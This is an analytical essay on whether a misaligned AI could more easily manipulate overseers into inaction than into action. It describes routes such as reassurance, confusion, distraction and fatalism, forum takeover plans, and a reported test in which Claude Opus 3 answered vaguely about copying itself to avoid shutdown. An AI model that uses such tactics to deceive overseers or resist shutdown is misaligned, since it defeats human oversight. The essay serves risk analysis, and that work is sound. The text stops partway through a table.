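# Manipulating People into Inaction or into Action: Which Is Easier for an AI?

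## What it means to manipulate people into inaction or into action

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry that an AI system might escape human control by influencing the people who control it. They also worry about a person, firm or government using an AI system to influence others. Discussions are often about an AI getting someone to act, such as by getting them to sign an order or hand over a password. But a system might also get what it needs if people leave things as they are, and people disagree about whether that is much easier to bring about.

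Suppose an energy ministry uses an AI system to advise the engineers who run the national grid. During training, the system learned a goal that its developers did not intend, and it could pursue that goal far better if it directly controlled the grid's switches.

In one version of the story, the engineers hold the switches and nobody plans to change that. For the system to get the switches, an official has to draft an order, lawyers have to clear it, the minister has to sign it and the engineers have to carry it out. Each of them has to do something new, and any one of them can stop the transfer by refusing.

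In the other version, the minister signed the order last year. Engineers are handing over the switches region by region, and they will finish in March unless the minister suspends the work. One engineer has found odd entries in the system's logs and has written a memo about them. The system now only needs the minister to let the handover continue, whether or not the minister reads the memo.

Both stories can end with the AI in control of the grid. In the first, the AI must manipulate people into action. In the second, it must bring about *induced inaction* (or passivity), where people who could interrupt a course of events let it continue because a manipulator has influenced them.

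### Manipulation and honest persuasion

If the system explains the odd log entries truthfully, and the minister thinks it over and decides to carry on, the system has not manipulated the minister. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with "rational persuasion", which uses honest and rational arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. It also cautions that researchers dispute where the line between the two falls.

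A definition by method is a little easier to apply. On this definition, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, and honest persuasion does neither. Some cases are still hard. Suppose the system sends the minister four accurate reports of smooth handovers abroad but leaves out a fifth, in which the operators lost control for an hour. This is deception, because the minister is misled even though every sentence is true. Now suppose the system vividly describes the winter blackout that a suspension might cause. If the risk is real and the system gives its size correctly, many people would call that fair warning. Others would point out that the vivid detail persuades people in a way the probability alone would not. This dispute affects how one reads the experiments because, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, they generally measure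 how far people's agreement with a statement moved, and both fair and unfair methods can produce a large shift.

Two transcripts that Bengio and colleagues reproduce fall fairly clearly on either side. In one, OpenAI's model GPT-4 talks to a participant who believes that burning jet fuel could not have brought down the World Trade Center, because it cannot melt steel. The model grants the point about melting and explains that steel loses about half its strength at 650 °C. In the other, researchers instructed Claude Opus 3, a model from Anthropic, to defend its goal at all costs, and then showed it messages suggesting that its managers would shut it down and replace it. When a message asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, the model reasoned that an open admission might lead the managers to find another way of shutting it down, and that it would do best to be vague and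 redirect their attention. It then answered that it was not sure what had happened. That answer aimed at inaction, since managers who cannot tell what happened have less reason to step in. (The researchers had ordered the model to protect its goal, so the transcript is evidence of what a model could do under instruction. It is much weaker evidence of what one would do unasked.)

Intent is a separate difficulty. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside count any case in which an AI system changes what its users believe as AI persuasion, and they deliberately do not require intent. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him. A minister could likewise stop worrying about the grid just because the AI system is polite and usually right. Nobody would have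 manipulated the minister, and inaction of this kind is already common. The fact that people ignore a danger is therefore not evidence that someone manipulated them into ignoring it.

### Who might manipulate, and whom

The system in the grid story is a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. A state or a company could want the same result for its own reasons. A firm that sells AI products gains if legislators leave the rules unchanged, and a government might gain if a rival's officials fail to notice what its software is doing. These cases can also be hard to tell apart. Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to give it a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, though nobody has established that an outsider could do this in practice. If a state managed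 it, the officials it targeted might see only what looked like a misaligned AI.

The people worth manipulating into inaction are those who can interrupt an AI's development or use. Members of the public can vote, protest or stop buying. Officials can suspend a project or refuse a licence. A developer's own staff can switch a system off or raise the alarm, and they often see the evidence first. *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, identifies the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. Its author suspects, without offering measurements, that they are unusually easy to win over because they got where they are by expecting AI to turn out well and, like everyone, they favour things they helped make. An AI that captured one such company could reach the people who use its chatbots, almost a billion in the author's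 estimate.

Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than human writing. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns run on their systems saw few signs that people widely shared the material, and only around 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. These last two findings concern posts aimed at crowds, so they would not include a single slanted briefing for one minister, which is all the grid story requires.

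### Doing nothing means leaving the present course alone

A person can be inactive while other people keep working on the thing that person leaves alone. In the second grid story, engineers work on the handover every day, and the minister does not intervene.

In AI development, overseers can do nothing while builders do a great deal, and a single message might encourage both. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a lot would be built even if every legislator in the world did nothing about AI for a year. A commenter under *slightly super persuasion will do* gives an example of such a message, in reply to a reader who asked what an AI would do with great persuasive power if it could not yet run a civilisation without humans. The commenter answered that it would convince everyone that alignment (the problem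 of giving AI systems the goals people intend) is solved, speed up the deployment of robots that can run things on their own, and then take over. Believing that alignment is solved would give regulators a reason not to intervene and robot manufacturers a reason to hire. The commenter adds that people would probably behave in much the same way if alignment really were solved, so an observer who watched only the regulators and the factories would have trouble telling whether it was.

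An official can therefore be busy and still count as passive in this sense. A minister who responds to the memo by commissioning a six-month study, while the engineers finish the handover in March, has not changed what happens.

Inaction also helps a manipulator only when events are already heading where the manipulator wants. If the law in the story instead made the handover lapse each spring unless the minister renewed it, a minister who did nothing would stop the project, and the system would need a signature again. So whether an AI needs people to act or to do nothing depends partly on the rules in force, which legislators can change.

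### Four routes to inaction

A manipulator who wants the minister to leave the handover alone could take any of four routes, or several at once.

1. Reassurance consists of messages that a danger is small or that someone is already handling it; the state it produces is complacency. The system tells the minister that the odd entries are a known display fault and that the supplier will fix it next month.
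2. Confusion leaves people unable to work out what is true, so that they put off deciding. Three technical reports arrive that contradict the memo and one another.
3. Distraction moves attention elsewhere. A scandal in another department fills the week, and the memo stays in the tray.
4. Fatalism is the belief that a danger is real but that nothing one does will change the outcome. The minister believes every word of the memo and concludes that other countries will hand over their grids regardless.

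These routes leave people in very different states of mind. A complacent minister thinks the danger is small, while a fatalistic one may think it is enormous, so a survey that asked only how worried people are would detect complacency but miss fatalism. Evidence that one route works is therefore weak evidence that the others do. Fatalism can also arise without a manipulator. The podcast Clearer Thinking, introducing an interview with Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether "resignation itself" is part of the danger from AI.

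### How far could words push a person?

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that talk could ever do anything very dramatic. He is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Caplan (2017) also called the fear that an unfriendly AI will soon end the world "fanciful", and bet against it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for holding it. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

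*Superpersuasion* means an ability to change beliefs or behaviour well beyond that of the most persuasive humans. People disagree about how likely it is partly because they disagree about which methods count. Caplan means persuasion by words alone, while some people who believe in superpersuasion include bribery, blackmail and even drugs, so it is not surprising that they find it more likely.

A blogger who leans towards Caplan's view has sorted the possibilities into levels. The blogger wrote the piece in one day to invite argument.

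| Level | What the persuader can do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, less well than a friend or a decent salesman | None; AI is already here |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best car salesman at a local dealership | Much persuasion is exchange, and an AI has no money, status or company of its own to offer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and give someone wholly new goals | Such leaders owed much to their circumstances and to having a poster on every corner |
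| 4a. Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Do the same to very many people at once, with a pitch for each | Past a hundred or so types of person, further tailoring may add little |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem spooky | Hypnosis seems to need a suggestible subject who goes along with it |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of | Brains may be too chaotic to predict, and speech too narrow a channel to steer them |

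The blogger guesses that level 4a is possible and might be quite frightening, but would be surprised if anything above it were possible, and very surprised by level 5. Level 2 is no longer much in doubt for at least some kinds of conversation. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that AI systems out-persuaded expert humans on policy questions and charitable giving in experiments on 6,923 people.

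The doubts about the upper levels rest on the idea that talking is a limited channel. The blogger likens an AI that can act only through conversation to a superhuman chess program playing with half its pieces, which the blogger assumes would lose to a mediocre player. How well the comparison fits depends on how long the conversation lasts. An AI has many more chances to influence someone over a year of daily advice, once that person has come to trust it, than it has in ten words.

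Bengio and colleagues report cases that parallel Caplan's example, in which users took their own lives after extended interactions with chatbots. Investigations continue, and it is not yet clear how much the chatbots contributed. These exchanges were also far longer than ten words, so they do not refute Caplan's claim, but they are a reason not to extend it to conversation in general.

Even if he is right that words cannot get people to do things that go violently against what they want, leaving a memo in the tray is not that kind of act for the minister. It has no immediate downside and is much like what ministers do with most memos. A manipulator might need no more than level 2 to bring it about. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum essay, describes a similar level of persuasion. It predicts that a powerful AI will be able to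 persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", for instance that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It adds that the AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to.

None of this shows that an AI could keep people quiet. *Slightly super persuasion will do* reports a friend's objection that societies, unlike computer operating systems, notice strange events, adapt and push back. The minister's inaction is also easy to secure only while it is normal. If the radio reports that a handover abroad has just blacked out a city, leaving the memo in the tray is no longer normal. The system would then have to overcome a strong wish to act, and Caplan's doubt about the power of words would apply to inaction too.

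## The view that inaction is the easier target

No standard paper seems to argue that an AI would find it much easier to keep people from acting than to get them to act. Parts of the view appear in forum discussions about other topics. Five quite different arguments support it, and some are much stronger than others.

### Most people are not acting already

On the day the engineer's memo arrives, the minister has no plan to suspend the handover, and neither do the lawyers, the rest of the cabinet or nearly anyone else in the country. If the AI system needs all these people to do nothing, they are already doing it, and the system only has to keep it that way. To get a signed order, it would have to get someone to act.

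People can also be inactive without having decided to be. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) point out that people often first have to recognise that there is a decision to make, and that they may not do so. A minister who takes the memo for a routine technical note never asks whether to suspend the work, so the system doesn't have to change the minister's mind.

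This argument is weaker than it seems, because we can't tell which kind of manipulation is harder from the number of passive people in the country. Most people would be passive even if the AI never spoke to them, and if nobody was going to suspend the handover, manipulating people gained the system nothing. Manipulating people into inaction only makes a difference with those who would otherwise have acted, and they are not typical. The engineer, for example, saw the odd log entries first-hand and took the trouble to write about them. The fair comparison is between stopping that engineer and getting a reluctant official to sign an order.

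The two also differ in timing, which favours action. The minister can suspend the handover on any day until March, so the system has to keep the minister passive on every one of those days, including the day after bad news, whereas it needs to get a signature only once.

### People favour omissions and the status quo

Now suppose the minister does see that there is a choice to make. Psychologists and economists have described two tendencies that would help the system. *Status quo bias* is the tendency to stick with an option because it is already in place. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

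Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Some students read that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among several investments. Others read that the great-uncle had left the money mostly in one of those investments, and that moving it would cost next to nothing. The investments were the same in both versions, but students were more likely to choose one if the money was already there. The authors then fitted a simple rule to the answers to all such questions. If *n* is the share of students who choose an option when nothing is in place yet, then:

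- the share who choose it when it is already in place is 0.17 + 0.83*n*;
- the share who choose it when something else is already in place is 0.83*n*.

Two options that would otherwise split people evenly therefore come out at about 59% to 41%.

Under this rule, the bias would help a manipulator a lot when people are nearly indifferent, and much less once most of them are convinced that they should act. Suppose 55% of officials would stop the handover if they were choosing afresh. With the handover under way, the rule predicts that about 46% would stop it, so the majority disappears. But if 90% would stop it when choosing afresh, about 75% still would. These figures are only an illustration, since the rule comes from students choosing among things like jobs, investments and car colours.

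The basic finding has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions in two experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found strong support for the bias in all but one, the choice of a car's colour.

In the grid story, though, letting the handover proceed changes who controls the grid, so a minister attached to the status quo might suspend the work to preserve it. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, report that they had in other work separated reluctance to act from attachment to the status quo, by asking about cases in which people have to act to keep things as they are. They found that people cared about the difference between acting and not acting, not about preserving the status quo. If that is right, the minister's reluctance to act would still help the system.

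In the first of their main experiments, Ritov and Baron asked 53 students to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it but has side effects that kill some children. A vaccine that kills 9 in 10,000 still saves a life overall. The students were asked how much risk the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme. Only 9% accepted a death rate of 9 or more, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine. When the students read that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, 47% accepted the maximum. Many students therefore objected to causing the death of a child who would otherwise have lived, even if more children died as a result.

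In another experiment, 40 students were very reluctant to vaccinate, but less so in relative terms as the vaccine's death toll rose. On average, they would use a vaccine that killed 10 children in 100,000 only if the flu would kill at least 2,584, about 258 times as many. For a vaccine that killed 1,000, the threshold was 10,693, about 11 times as many. A few very large answers could have raised these averages, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

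Two remarks by Ritov and Baron limit what a manipulator could expect from this. They write that most people in their studies show no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where 80% of the answers were below the highest death rate at which the vaccine still saved lives. They also report that people can show the opposite bias when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility. The second remark matters more here, because ministers and safety engineers hold such positions. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, go further and question whether the effect in the vaccination studies is about omission, or is a bias at all.

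*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45, meaning that judgements of acting and of not acting differed by a little under half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true effect could be small or fairly large. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. An earlier analysis by Yeung, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also used 21 samples but put the effect at 0.80, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. The 2021 paper also found a weaker effect for decisions, which are what a manipulator would want to influence, than for morality and blame.

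Defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, have a larger effect. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who would get an option unless they opted out with people who would get it only if they opted in. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, and for yes-or-no choices, the opt-out default raised the share of people who got the option by about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with ten of the 58 datasets showing no clear effect and two showing the opposite effect. Defaults also seemed to have less influence on environmental choices, and Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this may be because people have stronger preferences there.

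However, defaults don't always favour the kind of inaction a manipulator wants. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of people chose to donate when donating was the default and 42% when it was not. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% donated. The default against donating therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference, because it held back many people who were willing to donate. The current course of events could hold back willing officials in the same way. But a law like the one imagined earlier, under which the handover lapses each spring, would make the same effect work against the AI.

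These studies show that people lean towards inaction, but not how much harder a manipulator would have to work to get them to act than to keep them from acting. They mostly concern private choices such as investments, pensions and a child's vaccination. Ritov and Baron also asked about support for a vaccination law and got the same results as for decisions about one's own child, so the effect is not confined to private life. But their students were filling in a form about an imaginary flu. Nobody around them was panicking, organising a protest or resigning, as people might in a real public danger, and nobody was trying to manipulate them.

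### Induced inaction leaves little trace

Manipulating people into inaction leaves less evidence than manipulating them into action. If an AI system persuades a minister to sign an order, investigators have a dated document and lawyers who remember who asked for it. If it persuades the minister to ignore a memo, they have only the memo. If it persuades people not to protest, they have no event to examine and cannot interview the people who would have gone.

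People may also be less inclined to investigate a failure to act. Yeung, Yay and Feldman found that omission bias is stronger in judgements of blame than in decisions. A minister who signed away the grid would therefore probably face harsher questions than one who failed to stop the handover. This makes inducing inaction safer for the manipulator, though not necessarily easier. That safety still matters a lot, because a manipulator who is unlikely to get caught can fail and try again.

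The same point makes the claim hard to test. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread. We would expect that result if there were hardly any manipulation, but also if there were a lot of the kind that keeps people passive. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't confirm that this hidden kind exists, though people who already believe in it can mistake the lack of evidence for confirmation.

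But inaction that is invisible in one person can show up in a group. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found an example among Harvard University's employees, who could change their health insurance every year. Only about 3% did. An employee who keeps the same plan for years isn't necessarily biased, because they might simply like it. So Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees who had first enrolled before 1980 with new enrollees of the same age, who were choosing for the first time. In the youngest group, aged 21 to 31, 27.4% of the earlier enrollees had the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, against 6.4% of the new ones. Among those aged 52 to 61, it was 50.0% against 24.7%. Many of the earlier enrollees would presumably have picked another plan if they had been choosing for the first time.

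A ministry could similarly give half of its officials briefings from the AI system and the other half briefings from people, then count how many in each group ask for a suspension. It could also check whether the briefings are accurate, since they leave a record even when the resulting inaction does not. But the comparison needs a group that the system has not influenced. There is only one minister, and if nearly everyone in a country used the same chatbot, a comparison group would be hard to find.

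### Incompatible beliefs lead to the same inaction

In a hypothetical case, three officials could each press the minister to suspend the handover. Anna believes the system is safe. Ben believes that nobody can know whether it is safe, and that this uncertainty doesn't justify stopping a national project. Chloe believes it is dangerous but that it is too late to do anything. Although they disagree about the system's safety, none of them tries to stop the handover.

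The system can therefore succeed if each official settles on some belief that gives them no reason to act, even if that belief isn't that the system is safe. If Anna reads the memo and stops thinking the system is safe, she might still be open to Ben's view or Chloe's.

People can also have incompatible reasons for acting. One official might sign a handover order to save money, another to keep up with a rival country and another as a favour to a friend. But Anna, Ben and Chloe can stay passive without coordinating, whereas a handover requires a drafter, a lawyer, a minister and a team of engineers to do their parts of the same job. The argument is therefore strongest where action takes many people, and weaker where a single signature is enough.

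Telling different people different things is also risky. If Anna and Chloe compare notes and find that the same system told one of them there was no danger and the other that it was too late, they will have good reason to distrust it.

Ben's belief is the odd one of the three, because uncertainty about a danger could equally be a reason to take precautions. Ritov and Baron tested something similar with 28 students. In some versions of the flu story, they added that a small group of children was especially susceptible, either to the flu or to the vaccine, and that no available test could identify them. This should logically have made no difference, because the students were told that the overall chance of dying from the flu was unchanged, and they were still choosing an overall death rate for the vaccine. The table shows the highest vaccine death rate that students would accept, on average,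 in deaths per 10,000 children.

| What the students read | For their own child | For a law requiring vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| No susceptible group mentioned | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Some children are susceptible to the flu | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Some children are susceptible to the vaccine | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a chemical in the body that makes them susceptible | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Students became less willing to vaccinate when they learned that something was unknown about the vaccine, and even less willing when the description made the missing information more vivid. Missing information about the flu had no significant effect. A further experiment with 30 students had similar results. When told that a certain group was susceptible to the vaccine, 18 became less likely to vaccinate and 3 more likely, whereas 8 became less likely and 10 more likely when the group was susceptible to the flu.

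This suggests that saying "nobody knows" discourages action when the uncertainty is about the remedy. To keep Ben passive, the system would do better to say that nobody can tell which towns a suspension would black out than that nobody can tell how dangerous the system is. The experiments were small, and the students were always given the death rates. A real manipulator would probably also try to change people's estimates of the danger, and these experiments did not test how well that works.

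### People who trust nobody tend to stay put

The last argument is that an AI could make people passive by ruining their trust in everyone, including the AI itself. Suppose the minister has read five expert reports on the log entries, found each convincing, and then learned that three were fake. The minister may well stop reading such reports, which would let the handover continue.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a sympathetic account of something similar in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). The essay begins with a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought you should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if you don't like it. Alexander thinks that refusing to do so is often sensible. In a subject like history, a lay reader can find a persuasive book for each of several incompatible theories. If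 you would have been convinced by whichever book you picked up, being convinced tells you very little about what is true, so it is better to ignore the arguments and carry on as before.

If this is how sensible people respond when they can't tell good arguments from bad ones, an AI that could write a persuasive case for anything might make that response common. The engineer's memo would then fail even if it were completely right, because memos would no longer persuade the minister.

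But this kind of helplessness also protects people from the manipulator's arguments. A minister who has already decided to suspend the handover and no longer listens to arguments will be very hard to talk out of it. Distrust tends to keep people doing whatever they were doing before, so it helps the system only while their behavior serves its goals.

Someone who ignores clever arguments may also still follow habit, a doctor or a boss, and if the grid's chief engineer orders a halt, they will halt. Distrust of the people in charge, however, can make inaction less likely. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who did not trust whoever had designed the choice. People often go along with a default because they take it as a recommendation. If they suspect the motives of the people running the handover, they have less reason to leave the default in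 place.

An AI that teaches people to believe nothing they read will also have a harder time persuading them to act later.

### An AI that depends on people needs them to act

An AI might well want people to act. One that cannot run power stations, chip factories and data centres without people would not last long if everybody stopped working. It may also need people to build something new or give it a permission it does not have. If so, keeping people passive cannot be enough.

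*slightly super persuasion will do* is mostly about persuading people to act. It argues that an AI could gain power through human proxies by helping one or more people take over a country. Humans have managed this without AI, and twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever infrastructure their armies needed. An AI that controlled such a dictator could use that labour for its own ends. The paper argues that the dictators' success was not pure luck, and that an AI could support many candidates at once, put more effort into those who made progress, and wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. This plan would need a great many people to do things they were not already doing.

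The commenter's plan from the previous section depends on human action as well as inaction. Convincing everyone that alignment is solved fits the inaction view, but the AI would then speed up the deployment of robots to free itself from its dependence on people, and people would have to design, pay for and build those robots. Another commenter imagined a likeable AI whose talented human admirers improve its capabilities, win over politicians and discredit people who want to act against it, so a few people would be acting to keep many others inactive.

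Someone who thinks inaction is the easier target has a good answer to part of the objection that an AI depends on people's work. Grid engineers go to work because it is their job, and companies are already building data centres for their own reasons. If people will do everything the AI needs anyway, it doesn't have to persuade anyone to act, only to stop others from interrupting that work.

This answer fails when the next thing the AI needs is not already under way. For example, there may be no plans to build the factory it wants, its legal permission may be about to lapse, or the engineers may have walked out. People can then stop the AI by doing nothing, and their attachment to the status quo, reluctance to act and distrust of clever arguments all work against it.

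## The view that AI can move people to act as well

An AI that needs a signature, a new factory or a renewed permit has to get someone to act. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that current systems can do this fairly well, at least when the request is small.

### Real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. In each, the researchers assigned every participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. For most of them, the AI had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest, a control group, talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling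 or artificial sweeteners.

Afterwards, everyone could sign. To be counted as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and click a button. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. In the second experiment, two of the four models were newer and two of the eight petitions were different.

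The conversations also affected what people did with money. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could have switched the money to another charity. Participants could also click a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation. The AI conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

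The control group rated the same petitions but then talked about something else. The 19.7 points therefore include any effect of simply spending seven minutes on the cause, and a leaflet or a friend might have achieved some of that.

Several of these petitions asked people to help stop something. One opposed facial recognition, and another called on banks to stop fuelling the climate crisis. So the experiments also show that an AI can move people to act who are the kind of people that an AI that wanted the public to stay passive would have to keep quiet. In the grid story, an engineer worried about the log entries could use a chatbot to collect signatures against the handover.

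### Eight ways of asking

The second experiment compared eight strategies. One relied on facts about the issue. Another had people plan when and how they would sign, and a third led them through increasingly specific commitments. Others used emotion, anticipated regret, people's self-image, or evidence of what one person's action achieves. The last gave the model descriptions of all the others and let it choose among them as the conversation went on.

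All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were fairly small. Signing rose by 23.7 points with the combined strategy, 21.2 with planning and 20.6 with the series of commitments. It rose least with facts about the issue, by 16.2 points.

Some of these strategies are closer to manipulation than others. In all of them the AI hid its purpose, which is arguably deceptive in itself. But giving someone facts about child poverty appeals to their reasoning, while leading them from one small commitment to the next, until refusing would feel inconsistent, looks more like exploiting it. The factual approach was still about two thirds as effective as the combined strategy, so an AI might get most of the effect without much psychological pressure.

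### Changing minds and getting signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much people's attitudes to the petitions changed. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose exactly in step. Neither figure differed significantly from zero.

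These correlations compare conditions, not individual people, so they don't show that participants who changed their minds failed to sign. They are also imprecise. A standard calculation, which treats the conditions as independent, gives a 95% range of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The experiments could have missed a fairly strong relationship, especially because signatures varied so little between strategies.

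The results about information are more convincing. Attitudes changed more in conditions where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, while the correlations for signatures were −0.15 and −0.16. In the first experiment, telling the AI to use facts about the issue changed attitudes nearly three times as much as the other persuasive prompts did, but produced about the same number of signatures. These comparisons also involve few conditions, but the correlations were similar in both experiments.

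The second main finding is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters' attitudes had less room to rise, but a check by the researchers indicated that this did not explain the difference. They describe the analysis as exploratory, so somebody should repeat it before anyone relies on it heavily.

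Research on voter turnout similarly distinguishes changing people's views from *mobilisation*, which means getting people who already hold a view to act on it. *Demobilisation* means getting such people not to act. On this reading, the AI mobilised supporters and persuaded non-supporters, but did much less to get new supporters to sign.

### Getting action from people who disagree

Suppose the handover order still needs the signature of an official who opposes it. The AI has to change the official's mind and then get the official to sign. If the petition results carry over, a single conversation could make real progress on changing the official's mind but much less on getting the signature. The facts that help most to change the official's mind may not be what gets the official to sign.

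Made-up numbers can illustrate the loss. Suppose an AI can win over half of the people who disagree with it, and a further conversation would get an extra fifth of its supporters to act. It would gain 20 actions from 100 sympathetic people but only 10 from 100 opponents, and probably fewer, because recent converts are likely to be less committed than long-standing supporters. The petition experiments had no second conversation, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

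An AI can often avoid the problem by looking for people who already agree. A petition needs many signatures, but it doesn't matter whose they are. Likewise, if any one of twenty officials could approve the handover, the AI would only have to find one who liked the idea and hadn't got round to approving it. This wouldn't work if only the minister could sign and the minister was against it. The petition results are therefore much better evidence that an AI could get interchangeable, sympathetic people to act than that it could get a specific opponent to act.

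If attitudes and behaviour respond to different things, changing people's minds may be neither enough to keep them passive nor necessary for it. A minister whom the system has reassured about the danger might still suspend the handover because the chief engineer asks. The system might also get a worried minister to let the handover continue by suggesting that they wait until after the budget, without changing their opinion of the danger.

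### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) presents in full the experiments on 6,923 people that Clark reported. It analyses 18,978 conversations in which participants typed messages to either an AI or a person, without being told which. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

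The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further. The AI's lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 points over ordinary online workers.

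Among participants who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Some of these participants might have changed sides after any conversation, so the difference between the AI and the humans, about 16.5 points overall, is more informative than the 48%. This difference confirms that AI is good at the first of the two tasks.

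The AI may have won mainly because it wrote so much. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers slowed one version of the AI to an average of about 92 seconds per reply and adjusted its instructions every day so that its average message would be about as long as a debater's. The comparison group was 43 of the original debaters, who had since spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place.

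The unrestricted AI still led these coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the restricted AI's estimated lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

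The restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the best group of humans in the study. A rule limiting chatbots to short, slow messages might therefore remove their lead over experts but leave them very persuasive. The test also measured only attitudes, and extra facts did little to increase signatures in the petition experiments, so a slower AI might keep its lead when it asks people to act.

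In the fourth experiment, the researchers did ask people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser, to the model Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers had to type their messages and could not paste in prepared text, so they might do better in person.

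Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among those who replied, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they donated.

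This fading is a bigger problem for an AI that has to keep the minister passive until March than for one that needs a single signature. The minister can still suspend the handover once the reassurance wears off, whereas a donor who loses enthusiasm has already given the money. Fading is also a problem for acts that people must repeat, such as running a power station.

### When the AI has instructions to manipulate

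Neither of these papers isolates manipulation in the strict sense. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group talked to an AI instructed to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to an AI.

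Each participant then had two chances to act. The table shows what share of each group did so, worked out from the published counts.

| Action | AI told to manipulate | AI with a hidden goal only | Cards, no AI |
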